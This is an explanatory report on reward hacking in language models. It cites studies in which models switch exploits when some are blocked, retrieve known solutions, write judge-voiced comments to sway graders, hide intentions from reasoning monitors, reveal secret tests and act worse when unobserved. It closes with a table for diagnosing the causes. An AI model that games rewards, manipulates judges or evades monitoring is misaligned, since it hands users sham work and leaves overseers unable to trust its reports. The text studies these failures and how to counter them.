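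A test of the reward should also change the scoring. Beigi and colleagues copied their model at about training step 180, when it was cheating 40% of the time, and continued training the copies on different tests. When they blocked two exploits and left the third, the copies switched to whichever exploit still worked and cheated between 49% and 61% of the time. A fall in one kind of cheating is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped cheating.

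When Beigi and colleagues used the complete tests to reward another copy of the model, its cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its warning score hardly changed. The unchanged score alone is not alarming, because a model can understand an exploit without using it. But when they restored the original reward after 80 steps, cheating returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. A company that discovers an exploit late in training may therefore do better to repair the tests and restart from a point before the cheating began than to continue with the same model.

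### Evidence from recent language models

Rewards and benchmarks still have gaps that models can exploit. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for MIRI, collects evidence of current models doing so. In June 2026, the software company Cursor used an auditing model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of another programming benchmark. Transluce examined sessions in which people used models for their own coding work, and classed nearly 2% as severe cases of either misrepresenting success or weakening the checks on the work.

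These percentages are not comparable because the tasks, models and definitions differ. Retrieving a published fix may be acceptable to a customer, but it invalidates a benchmark meant to measure problem-solving.

Telling a model not to cheat had little effect in a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces. The model cheated in 80% of runs under the original instructions, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

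Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which measures how models exploit test cases, showed a similar pattern, except for Claude models, while SpecBench, a benchmark of long programming tasks, showed the opposite. Training also does not always produce cheating easily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, where reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another, and found that GPT-OSS models carry it over much more readily.

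Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. Thaman found that models which behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. A company that tests its assistant only on easy repairs could miss the cheating.

Another study in Rogero's report is relevant to Turner's argument that reward shapes an AI's habits without becoming its goal. Højmark and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what an automatic grader would score highly, then tested what it did when these conflicted. The model favoured what the grader would score highly, and did so more strongly as training went on. At least for o3, designers can't safely assume that reward training left the model with no interest in scoring well.

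To find cheating for *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR inspected unusually high scores, then read every run on the tasks where it had found cheating. The full reading uncovered many more attempts, because most attempts had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. Where scores were simply pass or fail, METR used another model to flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people had to check the results.

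A company can also monitor the assistant's written reasoning, but it should be careful about adding the monitor's output to the reward, because the monitor then becomes part of the proxy. Rogero cites work at OpenAI in which models trained this way learned to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

### Debate as a stronger reward

If the judge that supplies the reward is weak, the company can add a critic. Kenton and colleagues had the same model play two roles, one solving a mathematics problem and the other criticising the solution. After a little training, the model was stronger than the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

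Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments in the voice of the judge or critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. The table gives the highest accuracy on unseen problems.

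| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Judge alone** | 72.6% |
| **Judge after a debate** | 74.7% |
| **Correct answers** | 77.3% |

Accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate but declined when the judge worked alone. A company without correct answers would not know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is safer. The comparison used only three runs without debate, four with it and one with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical analysis overstates confidence because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

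Debate can also let the critic manipulate the judge. In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake. When the judge was much weaker, the critic invented quotations and false errors. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy, although both sides still used aggressive rhetoric.

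Some simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions sped up the hacking, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also used the correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic improved slowly, even though a version trained to classify the solutions directly learned to do it well. The judge may therefore limit what even an honest critic can achieve.

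Kenton and colleagues knew that debate had worked because they could check the answers to mathematics problems. The coding company would have to pay experts to review a sample of programs before it could claim the same. Wells and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy on easier problems, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge, so the result may not carry over.

### When the measure loses its meaning

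Even an outside evaluation can become uninterpretable if the AI cheats on it. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model exploited bugs and used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

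| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count as failure** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Leave out** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count as success** | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Counting cheating as failure may understate those abilities, since the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as the same as doing the work. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

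How to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a company wants to know whether its reward produced the intended behaviour, it should count cheating as failure, because the customer did not get the work they asked for. Finding out what the assistant could do if it tried requires tasks on which it cannot cheat, because once it has cheated, no scoring rule can show whether it could have done the task properly.

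If a later model is seen cheating less often, it has not necessarily improved. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse conduct. If visible misbehaviour dropped sharply in future models, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. The company should therefore keep some of its checks out of training and vary them.

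### Deciding which step to repeat

A bad result can come from the reward or from the assistant's failure to maximize it. To measure each error, the company can compare three actions: the one experts choose, the one the reward scores highest, and the one the assistant takes. Suppose experts would change 0.40 units of code to repair a fault, the reward is highest at 0.45, and the assistant changes 0.60. The reward accounts for 0.05 of the error, and the assistant accounts for the other 0.15.

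That departure may reflect the assistant's own preferences, unfinished training or a lack of ability. If more training removes the departure, training was unfinished. If the assistant makes the smaller repair when the company blocks larger ones, it is able to make that repair, and a preference becomes the more likely explanation.

When the assistant writes a program containing memorised answers, it takes the action that the reward scores highest, so the fault lies in the reward. The company can then show experts only the test results the reward was based on. If the experts approve the program from those results but reject it after reading the code, the measurement was too weak. If the reward measures everything relevant and still ranks the program too highly, the company has the wrong objective.

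The company should also test earlier versions of the assistant. If one does better on the independent measure, the company can stop training sooner or strengthen the penalty for departing from the base policy. Several causes can operate together, and fixing one may expose another, so the company has to repeat the checks after each change.

| Sign observed | Likely cause | Step to repeat |
|---|---|---|
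| **The reward and people rank sample trajectories differently, though both use the same facts** | Wrong objective | Ask people about the disputed pairs and revise the reward |
| **The assistant follows the reward in a new environment, and experts reject the result** | Wrong objective | Add that environment to the evidence about what people want |
| **The reward works with one learning algorithm and fails with a stronger one** | Wrong objective, hidden by weak training | Redesign the reward and test it with several algorithms |
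| **Experts approve work from its scores but reject it after a full inspection** | Weak measurement | Check what the evaluator can observe, and add inspections or fresh tests |
| **The result depends mainly on how evaluators count cheating** | Weak measurement | Close the exploits and run the evaluation again |
| **The proxy and the independent measure rise together, then separate** | Too much optimisation of a flawed proxy | Return to a version from before the split, repair the proxy and limit the change in policy |
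| **The assistant keeps choosing actions that score lower, although it can do better** | The AI's own preferences | Estimate the bias again and reset the rewards and limits |
| **The assistant behaves worse when it appears that nobody is checking** | The AI's own preferences | Tighten the limits and add monitoring that the assistant cannot predict |
| **Two AIs agree with each other, but independent checks show that both are wrong** | Shared preferences or collusion | Replace or separate the second AI and reset both rewards |
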